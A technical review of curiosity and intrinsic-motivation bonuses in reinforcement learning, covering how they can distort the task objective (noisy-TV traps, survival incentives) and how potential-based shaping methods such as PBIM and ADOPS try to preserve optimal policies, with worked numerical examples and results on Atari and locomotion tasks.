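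In most games, the score rose during training. Agents whose forward model used features from an inverse model outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those with fixed random features did so in 70%. If novelty and score were unrelated and each game were a coin toss, agents would outscore random play in at least 36 of the 48 games about once in 2,800 tries, so the two are probably linked in these games. However, outscoring random play is a weak test. Curious agents matched agents trained on the score in only some cases, and in a few games, including *Atlantis* and *IceHockey*, they did worse than random play.

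In *Breakout*, an agent rewarded only with a curiosity bonus can still raise its score. Each brick the ball destroys leaves a less familiar pattern, which makes the next screen harder to predict and so increases the bonus. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the original wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. The agent therefore has a reason to hit bricks and stay alive, which both raise its score.

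Two of the environments simulated robots. In one, the agent controlled an Ant with eight joints, using images instead of joint readings, and developed a movement that resembled walking. Burda and colleagues couldn't score it easily, because the usual reward measures progress along a track and a curious Ant may walk in any direction, and their evidence is a video. In the other, the agent controlled a paddle and learned to intercept and strike two balls. The results are interesting because nobody had told the agents to walk or juggle, but they don't show that curiosity produces a fast gait or a useful direction of travel.

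The study by Burda and colleagues doesn't measure sample efficiency. They got their agent through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* by increasing the number of parallel copies of the game from 128 to 2,048, and they state that the experiment was about performance, not learning from less data.

Burda and colleagues also ran a smaller set of experiments that combined the task reward with a curiosity bonus. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal, agents trained on the task reward alone never reached the goal. Agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time, although adding a source of random images to the maze, the noisy TV discussed in the next section, drastically slowed their learning. The bonus also improved the score in four of five Atari games with sparse rewards, using an untuned bonus weight of 0.01. Burda and colleagues limit their claim to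 tasks with sparse rewards. They write that ordinary reinforcement learning works well when the reward is dense, and that a bonus generally shouldn't help there.

### From games to gaits

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and game score agree because of how people design games. A good designer leads the player through new scenes and harder challenges and gives points along the way, so an agent that looks for new scenes also collects points. If that's the explanation, there is no reason to expect the same agreement in every robot learning task.

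When Mario moves to the right, the screen fills with things the agent hasn't seen, but a HalfCheetah running forward on a uniform track gets sensor readings that repeat with every stride. A steady gait soon becomes predictable and stops earning much of a bonus. An agent trained on curiosity alone would have little reason to keep running once it had learned how, whereas the task reward reinforces this repetition.

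Part of the *Breakout* mechanism might still apply. If the simulator returns a fallen Hopper to its upright starting position, and the agent treats this reset as an ordinary transition, as in Burda and colleagues' method, falling leads back to the agent's most familiar postures. Curiosity could then discourage falls, though it could also favour near-falls over a steady hop.

A curiosity bonus is thus most likely to help early in training, when the robot has not yet found a gait and almost any coordinated movement is new. The sparse-reward HalfCheetah results fit this account, since the bonus only had to get the robot 5 units forward often enough for the task reward to take over. To turn this early help into a good final gait, the designer needs a way to shift the balance between the two rewards during training.

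### Information gain since 2024

MaxInfoRL addresses this balance directly. Sukhija and colleagues train several forward models, each of which predicts the next state and the task reward. They then compute a bonus from the disagreement between the models:

b = Σ log(1 + dᵢ² / σ²)

where dᵢ² is the variance of the models' predictions for quantity i, and σ is the assumed level of noise in the environment, which they set to 0.001. The formula is an upper limit on the information the agent can expect to gain from an action.

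The logarithm makes this bonus fade much more slowly than the disagreement between the models. The earlier pair of models predicted (1.0, 0.2) and (1.2, −0.2), so the variances are 0.01 and 0.04, which give a bonus of about 19.8 if the reward prediction is left out. If further training shrinks the differences between their predictions to a tenth, the variances fall a hundredfold, but the bonus only falls to about 10.6. Sukhija and colleagues also normalise the bonus during training, so its absolute size matters less than these proportions.

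MaxInfoSAC adds an information-gain bonus to soft actor-critic (SAC), which already rewards randomness in the actions. The two terms have separate weights, and the algorithm adjusts both automatically. To set the bonus weight, it compares the current policy's expected information gain with that of a slowly updated copy of the policy. It raises the weight when the current policy's expected gain is lower than the copy's and reduces it when the gain is higher. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a fixed bonus weight for each task.

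Sukhija and colleagues compared MaxInfoSAC with plain SAC and four SAC-based methods that use a bonus. Two of these train on the bonus alone for the first quarter of the interaction, then on the task reward. A third adds a normalised bonus to the task reward, and the fourth, based on EIPO, adjusts the bonus's weight by checking whether the bonus is reducing the agent's task reward. Across standard control and locomotion tasks, MaxInfoSAC matched or beat all of them, while each of the others failed on some task. The results are learning curves averaged over five seeds, with bands of one standard error. With five runs, a band of that width would miss the true average more than a third of the time, so small gaps between the curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

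The most informative tests added a penalty for large actions to Pendulum, CartPole and Walker. The penalty creates a local optimum in which the agent does nothing, much like standing still on Ant. SAC struggled, especially on CartPole and Walker. MaxInfoSAC did best and effectively solved Pendulum within 10,000 steps. These results support the claim that bonuses help agents escape local optima, which the sparse-reward experiments mostly did not test.

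The same tests show that a bonus alone is not enough. The method that simply summed the rewards used the same kind of information gain as MaxInfoSAC and still did poorly. The EIPO-based method reduced its bonus weight to zero too early. The two methods that explored first did better, but Sukhija and colleagues had tuned the length of the exploration phase by hand. How the algorithm combines the rewards seems to matter at least as much as which bonus it uses. When Sukhija and colleagues replaced information gain with a version of random network distillation, MaxInfoSAC lost some of its advantage but remained well ahead of SAC.

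On a simulated Unitree H1, a commercial humanoid robot, MaxInfoSAC did better overall than SAC at walking and running but took slightly longer to learn to stand. Standing requires little exploration, so a bonus helps little there. For humanoids controlled from camera images, the researchers added the bonus to DrQv2, an algorithm designed for visual control, and report large gains in both final return and sample efficiency. When they switched off the random noise in the actions, DrQv2 alone struggled to learn to walk, but DrQv2 with the bonus still outperformed ordinary DrQv2 with its noise on. This is some of the most direct evidence that a bonus can replace random exploration on a locomotion task.

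MaxInfoSAC's extra models take time to train. On the same graphics card, 100,000 steps took about 17 minutes with SAC and 39 with MaxInfoSAC in one software library. In a faster library, they took 5.6 minutes with SAC and 7.3 with MaxInfoSAC. To save computing time as well as practice, MaxInfoSAC would have to reach a given return in fewer than about 43% of SAC's steps in the first library, or 77% in the second.

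The theory is less developed than the experiments. Sukhija and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method has sublinear regret, meaning its average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. But the proof covers a problem in which actions don't affect later states, so it doesn't guarantee how quickly a robot will learn to walk.

Whether the bonus helps at all can also depend on how the agent uses it. Caron and colleagues tested information gain on a noisy version of MountainCar with a budget of 1,000 steps, giving the same bonus to two kinds of agent. A PPO agent received the bonus only after visiting a state. The other agent trained its policy on 100-step trajectories simulated with its learned models, so it could aim for informative states in advance.

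With constant noise, the PPO agent's average return over 20 runs was −1,000, the same as a random agent's. The planning agent averaged −425 and solved the task in 17 of the 20 runs. It solved the task in only 10 when Caron and colleagues replaced information gain with the overall uncertainty of the predictions, which includes noise that practice cannot remove. Planning and the choice of bonus both made a large difference, though on a task far simpler than locomotion. PPO also had very few steps to learn from, whereas Houthooft and colleagues collected 5,000 steps on their version of MountainCar before each policy update.

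## The case that curiosity bonuses distort the objective

An agent trained on the task reward plus a curiosity bonus learns to maximise the sum, and the best policy for the sum may perform poorly on the task. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) express this with two expected returns, J_task and J_bonus. The policy that maximises J_task + βJ_bonus, where β is the weight on the bonus, need not maximise J_task, which is what the designer measures.

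### Walking against flailing

Suppose a robot can either walk or flail about on the spot, with these rewards per step:

| | Task reward | Bonus | Combined, β = 0.5 | Combined, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Flailing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 2.0 |

Flailing lowers the task reward by 0.8 per step and raises the curiosity bonus by 0.8, so it yields a higher combined reward once the bonus weight β exceeds 1. At β = 2, a robot that maximises the combined reward over a 1,000-step episode earns a task return of 200 instead of the possible 1,000.

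What happens later in training depends on why flailing earned its bonus. If the robot's forward model predicted flailing poorly only because it had seen too little of it, the bonus shrinks as the robot flails. At β = 2, walking again earns more total reward than flailing once the flailing bonus drops below 0.5. When both movements earn a bonus of 0.1, walking earns more at every β. In that case, the bonus has slowed training without changing which policy is best in the end.

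If flailing stays unpredictable however long the robot practises, its bonus stays at 0.9 and it remains the best policy for any β above 1. Practising walking makes this slightly worse, because walking's bonus falls from 0.1 to zero as it becomes fully predictable, which lowers the β above which flailing is best from 1 to about 0.89.

Even a temporary distraction can hurt learning. Chen and colleagues describe a small map on which every location is new at the start, so novelty bonuses cover it evenly. The task rewards lie along the top and are easy to find, but the agent can also raise its combined reward by wandering along a corridor at the bottom, and it may get stuck doing so. They suggest this as a possible reason for mixed results on Atari, where an RND bonus helps a lot in *Montezuma's Revenge* and hurts in *James Bond*. The scores alone don't show that novelty distracted the *James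 Bond* agent.

The task reward and the curiosity bonus do not always conflict. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves that, in a task where the agent must reproduce a dictated sequence of symbols, the best policies are the same at every bonus weight. The bonus in that task is never negative and depends only on what the agent has observed, and each further correct symbol raises the task return without lowering the total bonus. For the sparse version of the task, the result also requires a high enough discount factor. Locomotion has no such guarantee, because a robot can easily find movements that are both novel and useless.

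### What practice can and cannot teach

The argument that the distortion lasts depends on the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more experience removes it, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself and remains however much experience the robot gets.

Suppose an agent can toss two coins. One is a trick coin with the same face on both sides, but the agent doesn't know which face. The other is fair, and the agent knows it. Before the first toss, the agent has one bit of uncertainty about each coin. If heads counts as 1 and tails as −1, the best prediction for either coin is 0, so a bonus of half the squared prediction error gives the agent 0.5 for the first toss of each. After that, the agent earns nothing for tossing the trick coin but still earns 0.5 for every toss of the fair one. An information-gain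 bonus would give it one bit for the first toss of the trick coin and nothing for any toss of the fair one.

Caron and colleagues write the general relation as

uncertainty about the next state = expected information gain + average randomness that would remain if the dynamics were known

A bonus based on the whole left-hand side keeps rewarding randomness. They also prove that, because a bonus based on information gain alone fades, the agent's value estimates converge to those of the original task.

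Randomness matters most when it varies from state to state. If a robot's sensors are equally noisy in every posture, the noise raises the prediction error by the same amount everywhere, which doesn't change how movements compare in episodes of fixed length. But if the readings are noisier when the robot shakes, shaking earns an extra bonus. Caron and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple curve-fitting problem. When the noise was concentrated in one region, overall uncertainty peaked there even though the model had plenty of data, while information gain stayed low.

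In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), agents with an information-gain bonus explored better in deterministic environments but had trouble in random ones, because the computed gain often mixed uncertainty that learning could reduce with randomness that it couldn't.

### The noisy TV

The noisy-TV problem is named after a thought experiment in which an agent with a prediction-error bonus has a reason to watch a television forever because it shows random images. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies this as reward hacking, since the agent maximises its training reward at the expense of the task.

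Burda and colleagues tested this by adding a TV to their nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, both with fixed random features and with features from an inverse model. When the experiment ran long enough, some agents still came to reach the goal consistently, so the distraction is strong but not always permanent. How often agents recover is uncertain because the study's curves normally average only three runs.

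They built the maze because they had not seen the problem in their Atari experiments. It appeared there soon afterwards, when Burda and colleagues compared RND with a forward-model bonus in games with "sticky actions", where the simulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the forward-model bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so the prediction error never went away. A little randomness in the controls was enough to cause the problem without a TV, because small differences near the boundary have large effects. The agent's final average score was 400, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for PPO without a bonus.

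Learned features are only a partial defence. Pathak and colleagues divide the causes of change in an observation into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that affect it, and things it neither controls nor is affected by. Good features should represent the first two and ignore the third, such as leaves moving in the wind. They don't exclude a TV with a remote control. Changing the channel is one of the agent's actions, so an inverse model needs features that represent the change of picture to predict which action the agent took. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the remote control as the known weakness of this approach. Counting visits doesn't solve the problem either, as Pathak and colleagues note, because every image has a count of one if all the images are different.

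A bonus for learning progress should do better, because a model makes no lasting progress on pure noise. The evidence is mixed, and results seem to depend on the details of the method. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests several bonuses on a grid in which half the cells are random. With a plain prediction-error bonus, the share of visits to the learnable half fell from 11.2% early in training to almost zero by step 15,000 and stayed there. A simple learning-progress bonus, which measured the improvement from a single update, also wrongly rewarded visits to noisy cells and could do worse than moving at random. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), by contrast, existing bonuses performed worse in random environments, while a new learning-progress method did well with and without noise. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) still describes learning noise-proof features as an open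 problem, particularly when the agent's own actions produce the noise.

### Contacts, falls and sensor noise

There is little direct evidence from locomotion. The noisy-TV experiments mostly use games, mazes and grids, and no published test seems to isolate foot contacts, falls or sensor noise as a source of lasting bonus.

Foot contacts could plausibly cause the same problem as the boundary between rooms, because a small difference in timing changes the outcome sharply. Suppose a foot is moving down at 2 metres per second and will stop when it touches the ground, and the model considers it equally likely that this happens on this step or the next. Its best prediction is 1 metre per second. If the bonus is half the squared error, it is 0.5 either way. In a deterministic simulator, a better model could eventually learn the exact timing, so the bonus should fade. On a physical robot with uneven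 ground and imprecise sensors, part of the error may never disappear. The robot could then get a larger bonus by stamping than by placing its feet smoothly.

Robot manipulation offers some support for the idea that contacts attract curious agents. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) added a surprise bonus to encourage the robot to touch objects. It withheld the bonus until the model had trained for 20,000 steps in simulation, or 8,000 on the real robot, so that early errors would not count as discoveries. Contact was part of that task, but in locomotion extra contact may be a waste of energy or a fall.

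The closest locomotion result is evidence against such distortion. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated OP3, a small humanoid with 20 joints, for 100,000 episodes on a prediction-error bonus alone. The robot learned to balance, then to stumble forwards and backwards, and its behaviour kept changing as the forward model learned to predict each new movement. If some contact had stayed unpredictable and kept producing a large bonus, the robot might have settled on it. The same method on a simulated arm did not end in spinning motions either, although Groth and colleagues mention that earlier work had seen them. The humanoid timeline comes from one simulated run, so it can't rule out the problem on other robots.

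Curiosity bonuses can also distort the objective by making a robot abandon a behaviour once it has become predictable, which is just when a designer would want to keep it. Groth and colleagues address this by saving copies of the policy during training and reusing them as skills for later tasks.

A bonus can also draw an agent toward danger without any randomness. Burda and colleagues found that once their RND agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with hazards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such states stay novel because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. Near-falls might attract a legged robot in the same way, because they are usually brief and give the predictor little data to train on.

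### When a constant bonus rewards survival

A bonus that settles at the same positive value for every movement is harmless on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, where all episodes have the same length. On tasks where a fall ends the episode, it acts as an extra reward for staying up and can change which gait is best.

Suppose a Hopper can use a careful gait that earns a task reward of 1.5 per step and lasts the full 1,000 steps, or a fast gait that earns 4 per step but ends in a fall after 500. Without discounting, the fast gait has the higher task return, 2,000 against 1,500. Now add a constant weighted bonus of k per step:

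careful gait: 1,500 + 1,000k

fast gait: 2,000 + 500k

The careful gait scores higher once k exceeds 1, even though the bonus carries no information about either gait. Noise, model limits and normalisation can each leave a constant like this.

The cause is the rule that assigns zero value to everything after an episode ends. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) explains that when rewards are always positive, this rule makes ending an episode look worse than it should. That helps if the episode ends in failure but hurts if it ends in success. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes an example with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and stop. If every step gives a reward of 1, it should keep going, and if every step gives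 −1, it should stop at once. An algorithm that always assigns positive rewards will pass the first test and fail the second without having learned anything about the task.

Agents can learn to prolong an episode instead of finishing the task. In imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for resembling an expert, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents with always-positive rewards ran every episode to the time limit and never learned the task. Those tasks ended on success, so an agent that finished one stopped earning reward.

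On locomotion tasks, the curiosity bonus and the task objective partly agree, since a robot must stay upright to run. Groth and colleagues' humanoid spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance, with no task reward, because ending an episode early cut off its bonus. A constant reward per time step might have taught it the same thing, so the result may not show a benefit specific to curiosity.

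*Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a two-legged walker with survival rewards of 0, 1 and 5 per step, then scored the policies without that reward. A reward of 1 clearly worked best. With 0, a basic walking gait was too hard to discover, and with 5, the algorithm collected the survival reward at the expense of the other rewards. A curiosity bonus that settled at a weighted value of 4 would in effect raise the default survival reward from 1 to 5. So a constant bonus can help when a task gives too little reward for staying up and do harm when it already gives enough. It also makes comparisons with an agent that has no bonus hard to interpret unless that agent receives an equal constant reward.

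### Rewards that fail to produce exploration

A curiosity bonus may hurt performance on the task and also fail to make the agent explore well. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that a policy can maximise such a reward and still gather less information than another policy could.

Their example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns its display off. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule that produces them. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

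Inspection is better because it gives an agent all the information that playing does, and more. An agent that inspected could generate a fake display from the known rule, add what it heard from the alarm, and so reproduce everything a playing agent would have seen. A playing agent can't do the reverse, because after any finite period of silence it has the same record whether the alarm will ring later or never. Whatever it answers, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases. If the agent inspects with probability s, this worst-case error is (1 − s)/2.

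Viteri and colleagues then work out which policies maximise each reward:

| Reward | Best choice at startup | How the rewards are totalled |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus | play | over any fixed span of at least 64 steps |
| Surprise at the observation | play | with any discount factor below 1 |
| Empowerment (the agent's influence on what it observes) | play | with any discount factor below 1 |
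| Information gain | inspect | with any discount factor below 1 |
| Information gain | no preference | over unlimited time without discounting |

The count bonus goes wrong because it rewards variety. For a label the agent has already seen n times, the bonus is 1/√(n + 1). After inspection, nearly every observation is a zero, so after 100 zeros the next one adds only about 0.1. The active display keeps producing other labels, and one that has appeared a dozen times still adds about 0.28. A surprise bonus rewards the random digits even though the agent knows their exact probabilities, just as it rewards flips of a coin the agent knows is fair.

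Information gain ranks the policies correctly here, except when future gains are not discounted. A playing agent learns slowly from the silence, and over unlimited time its expected gain adds up to the same two bits that an inspecting agent gets, so without discounting the two policies tie. The result is more reassuring when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each one a nonzero probability. The undiscounted total is then higher for any policy that gathers strictly more information.

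Curiosity rewards that sound similar can favour different actions. In a separate example, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time but never the fourth. Information gain favours the first action. Two other rewards, which measure how far the agent's beliefs move at each step, favour the second if the agent discounts future rewards only slightly, because several small movements add up to more than one large one.

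These results concern exact optima, and Viteri and colleagues say they are not claims about training. A learning agent never finds the exact optimum, and it may pick up useful evidence by accident. A robot in a simulator also starts again after each episode, so it rarely faces an irreversible choice. The alarm environment has no task reward, and nothing in it moves. The work still matters for locomotion. People often blame the optimiser or the size of the network when a curious robot explores badly, but with some bonuses a perfect optimiser would do no better.

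### Making the bonus small or temporary

The obvious reply is to keep β low. For a small enough weight the possible damage has a simple limit. Let π be the best policy for the combined reward and π* the best for the task. Since π does at least as well as π* on the combined reward,

J_task(π*) − J_task(π) ≤ β × [J_bonus(π) − J_bonus(π*)]

If the bonus lies between 0 and 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the bracket cannot exceed 100, so the loss is at most 100β, even if the bonus never fades. With β = 0.01, the loss is at most 1. A HalfCheetah that receives a reward of 2 per step has a discounted return of about 200, so the bonus could reduce that return by at most half a percent.

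The same weight does not protect a sparse task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, because a loss of 1 is the whole return. Limiting the loss to 1% of that reward would require β = 0.0001. A bonus that small can still guide a robot that has found no other reward, but an ordinary control cost could easily outweigh it and make standing still the better choice.

On dense tasks, a low weight can also make the bonus too weak to be useful. Suppose the robot in the first example has not yet learned to walk. Shuffling earns it a task reward of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.1, while a half-learned stride would earn a task reward of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.5. The stride loses 0.4 of task reward and gains 0.4 of bonus, so it scores higher than shuffling only if β is above 1. But when β is above 1, flailing scores higher than even a finished walk, so no constant weight can make the stride score higher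 than shuffling and also keep walking the best policy.

In principle, lowering β over time avoids that contradiction, because walking is the best policy again once the bonus is gone. But the robot starts this last phase from whatever the bonus taught it. At β = 2, flailing also earned more reward than the half-learned stride, so the robot may have spent the early phase practising the wrong movement. It would then have lost that training time and would have to discover how to walk with only random noise to guide exploration.

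A schedule also has to suit the task. Chen and colleagues found that different tasks need different weights and that a fixed weight during training was not the best choice. They describe tuning each task separately as tedious and often computationally infeasible. Trying five starting weights with three rates of decay, and five runs of each combination, takes 75 training runs for a single robot. If a bonus halves the practice needed in the final run, the search takes far more practice than the bonus saves, unless the same settings carry over to other tasks.

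Some methods change the form of the bonus so that the best policy stays the same at any weight. Chen and colleagues keep the ordinary bonus and use EIPO to adjust its weight automatically. This removes the need to search for a weight by hand, but in Sukhija and colleagues' tests, the EIPO-based method switched the bonus off too early.

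## The case that a bonus can be added without changing the objective

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and added a reward for making progress towards it. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward on every lap without reaching the goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes this failure as the motivation for a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. They found a form of added reward that leaves the best policies unchanged, however large the added reward is. To make curiosity bonuses safe, researchers often try to fit them into that form. Others keep the ordinary bonus and limit how much task reward the agent may lose because of it.

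### Potential-based shaping

The designer gives every state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back down. Suppose it passes through states with potentials 0, 2 and 5, then returns to a state with potential 0. Without discounting, the added rewards are 2, 3 and −5, which sum to zero. A bicycle rider with this reward would lose on one half of each circle what it gained on the other. The result also holds with discounting. At γ = 0.99, the added rewards are 1.98, 2.95 and −5, and their discounted sum, 1.98 + 0.99 × 2.95 − 0.99² × 5, is again zero.

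Over an episode of N steps, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

shaped return = task return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, and in a task that never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero. The shaped return then differs from the task return by a constant. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, restate the theorem in terms of Q(s, a), the return expected after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on:

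Q_shaped(s, a) = Q_task(s, a) − Φ(s)

The same amount comes off every action available in a state, so the best action stays the best.

A good potential can still make learning much faster. If the designer knew V\*(s), the best return achievable from each state, and used it as the potential, the shaped reward would average zero for the best action and less than zero for every other action. The robot would then only have to look one step ahead. Nobody knows V\* in advance, but a rough guess, such as a higher potential for standing than for lying down, can also help. A bad guess slows learning without changing which policy is best. Bahrpeyma notes that there are good theoretical answers to whether shaping preserves the solution, but far fewer to whether it makes the solution easier to find.

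When an episode ends early, the robot's choices can affect the added return. Suppose a Hopper lunges into a state with potential 5 and falls after 50 steps. The leftover term is 0.99⁵⁰ × 5, or about 3, and a different fall would leave a different amount. Grześ proposed fixing this in 2017 by setting the potential of the final state to zero, whatever that state is. When the Hopper falls, it then loses the potential it had built up.

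Clipping the reward can also break the cancellation. If the training software limits rewards to between −3 and 3, the sequence 2, 3, −5 becomes 2, 3, −3, and the agent again earns reward for riding in circles, gaining 2 on every loop.

### Bonuses that depend on the agent's history

The original theorem requires a fixed potential that depends only on the state, but a curiosity bonus for the same state changes as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change with time. Forbes and colleagues extended it to potentials that depend on anything in the agent's training history, provided that the two end terms together do not depend on the current action.

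A curiosity bonus also isn't usually written as a change in potential. Forbes and colleagues get around this by noticing that any stream of rewards is a difference of its own future sums. If U_t is the discounted total of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode, then

b_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}

which has the form of potential-based shaping with a potential of −U_t. The only thing missing is the right value at the end of the episode. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus as usual until the last step and then takes all of it back. Without discounting, an agent that had received bonuses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would get −0.6 at the end. The agent never needs to know U_t in advance.

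PBIM would remove the survival incentive in the earlier example of a careful and a fast Hopper gait. It would subtract each gait's accumulated bonuses at the end of the episode, so the fast gait would score higher at any bonus weight.

The proof assumes that episodes end and that the bonus at each step does not depend on the agent's future actions. ICM and RND meet the second condition, but empowerment does not.

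Forbes and colleagues explain that a bonus can help even though it always sums to zero, because the offsetting penalty arrives so late that the agent takes a long time to connect it with the movements that earned the bonus. In the meantime, the agent explores to get the bonus. The benefit therefore depends on the value function being wrong for a while, and it disappears if the agent learns the connection before it has solved the task.

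The delay also attaches a huge penalty to the last states of an episode. This makes them look bad, even though in an exploration task they may be the most interesting states the agent has reached. A normalised version of PBIM reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each step's bonus, so that the final penalty is zero on average.

Forbes and colleagues tested both versions with PPO on DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was a weight divided by the number of times the agent had visited the state during the episode. The table shows their weakest and strongest settings, which also differed in discount factor (0.99 and 0.995).

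| Training reward | Weak bonus: steps to converge | Weak bonus: final episode length | Strong bonus: steps to converge | Strong bonus: final episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.95 million | 35.9 | never | – |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 million | 37.1 | never | – |
| Normalised PBIM | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

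With the strong bonus, normalised PBIM converged almost five times as fast as the ordinary bonus and found shorter routes. With the weak bonus, the ordinary version converged fastest, and the agent without a bonus eventually found the shortest routes. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the PBIM agent learned about the repayment too early in this easier setting. They report the spread across 16 parallel copies of the environment, which is weak evidence of how much separate training runs would differ.

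In a second test, an agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal without falling off. The researchers chose RND partly because it was poorly suited to such a small world. Agents with plain RND kept exploring and never reached the goal. PBIM without normalisation also failed, but agents with normalised PBIM did as well as those without a bonus. On a longer cliff, normalised PBIM gave higher returns than no bonus, but none of the methods produced a stable solution.

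### Repaying the bonus in long episodes

Discounting causes problems for PBIM in long episodes. A correction at step N must equal the bonuses it cancels when both are discounted to the start of the episode. Its size is therefore the discounted total of those bonuses divided by γᴺ⁻¹. In DoorKey at γ = 0.995, the correction is at most about 25 times that total.

Cancelling the bonuses on the final step of a 1,000-step episode at γ = 0.99 requires a penalty about 23,000 times their discounted total. A robot that received a bonus of 0.1 per step would have a discounted total of about 10 and a final penalty of roughly 229,000, whereas a step of steady running might earn it only about 2. No value network trained on ordinary rewards is likely to handle a penalty that large. Normalisation makes the average correction zero, but an imbalance of just 0.01 in the discounted total still produces a final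 reward or penalty of about 229.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened on *Montezuma's Revenge*. With RND as the bonus, neither version of PBIM scored a point. The researchers ran each version only once, but they traced the failure to the exploding final term, and the arithmetic strongly supports that explanation.

An obvious alternative is to take the bonus back sooner. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises PBIM into a family of methods called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). Each bonus must be repaid in full exactly once, and never before the agent receives it, but the designer can choose when. With a delay of one step, the added reward is

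b_t − b_{t−1}/γ

so a bonus of 0.5 costs about 0.505 on the next step. Nothing explodes. However, the agent has only one step in which to mistake the bonus for a real gain, so the bonus gives it much less reason to explore. A delay of one step did best in preliminary tests on *Montezuma's Revenge*, yet in the main comparison, with ten runs per version, it still scored significantly below plain RND.

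Another approach, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), reduces the bonus linearly to zero, in this case by the middle of training. The score was good at first, fell sharply as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. Removing the bonus restored the original objective, but the agent did not retain what the bonus had helped it find.

Forbes and colleagues therefore proposed a method that changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter the ranking of actions. The method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), estimates the values of the task reward and the bonus separately. Suppose that in some state the current policy has a task value of 10 and a bonus value of 1, for a total of 11. An unfamiliar action has a task value of 9 and a bonus value of 4, so its total of 13 makes it look better than the policy even though it is worse at the task. ADOPS cuts the action's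 bonus by slightly more than 2, which brings the total just below 11. If the action's bonus value had been 1.5, its total would have been 10.5, and ADOPS would not have changed the bonus. If an action is at least as good at the task as the policy, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary to keep its total from falling below the policy's.

ADOPS works even when episodes never end and when the bonus depends on future actions. Its proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve. The first assumption is a serious one on a robot. Early in training, accurate estimates would correctly rate a half-learned stride below a practised shuffle, because they measure what the current policy can do with the stride. ADOPS would then remove the bonus that might have kept the robot practising it.

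A variant called ADOPES avoids some of this by starting with the full bonus and phasing in the correction during training. It was the best method on *Montezuma's Revenge* and the only one whose advantage over plain RND was reported as statistically significant (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). Every version of ADOPS clearly beat PIES and the repayment methods. The evidence that ADOPES improves on RND is modest because it comes from a single game and is one of several comparisons. None of the paper's methods was tested on a walking robot.

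### The value of information

Repaying a bonus at the end of each episode treats exploration as something to be cancelled out. *BAMDP Shaping*, by Aly Lidayan, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, starts from the idea that exploration can be worth something in itself. They describe the agent's situation by its physical state together with its history, h, which contains everything it has observed so far. The value of the information in that history is the extra return that an ideal learner could expect because of it:

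value of information = V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)

where h₀ is the history at the start of learning. Exploring an empty part of a maze has a positive value, because the learner can now search a smaller area. Watching random images on a television adds to the history but has no value, because no learner could use it to earn more.

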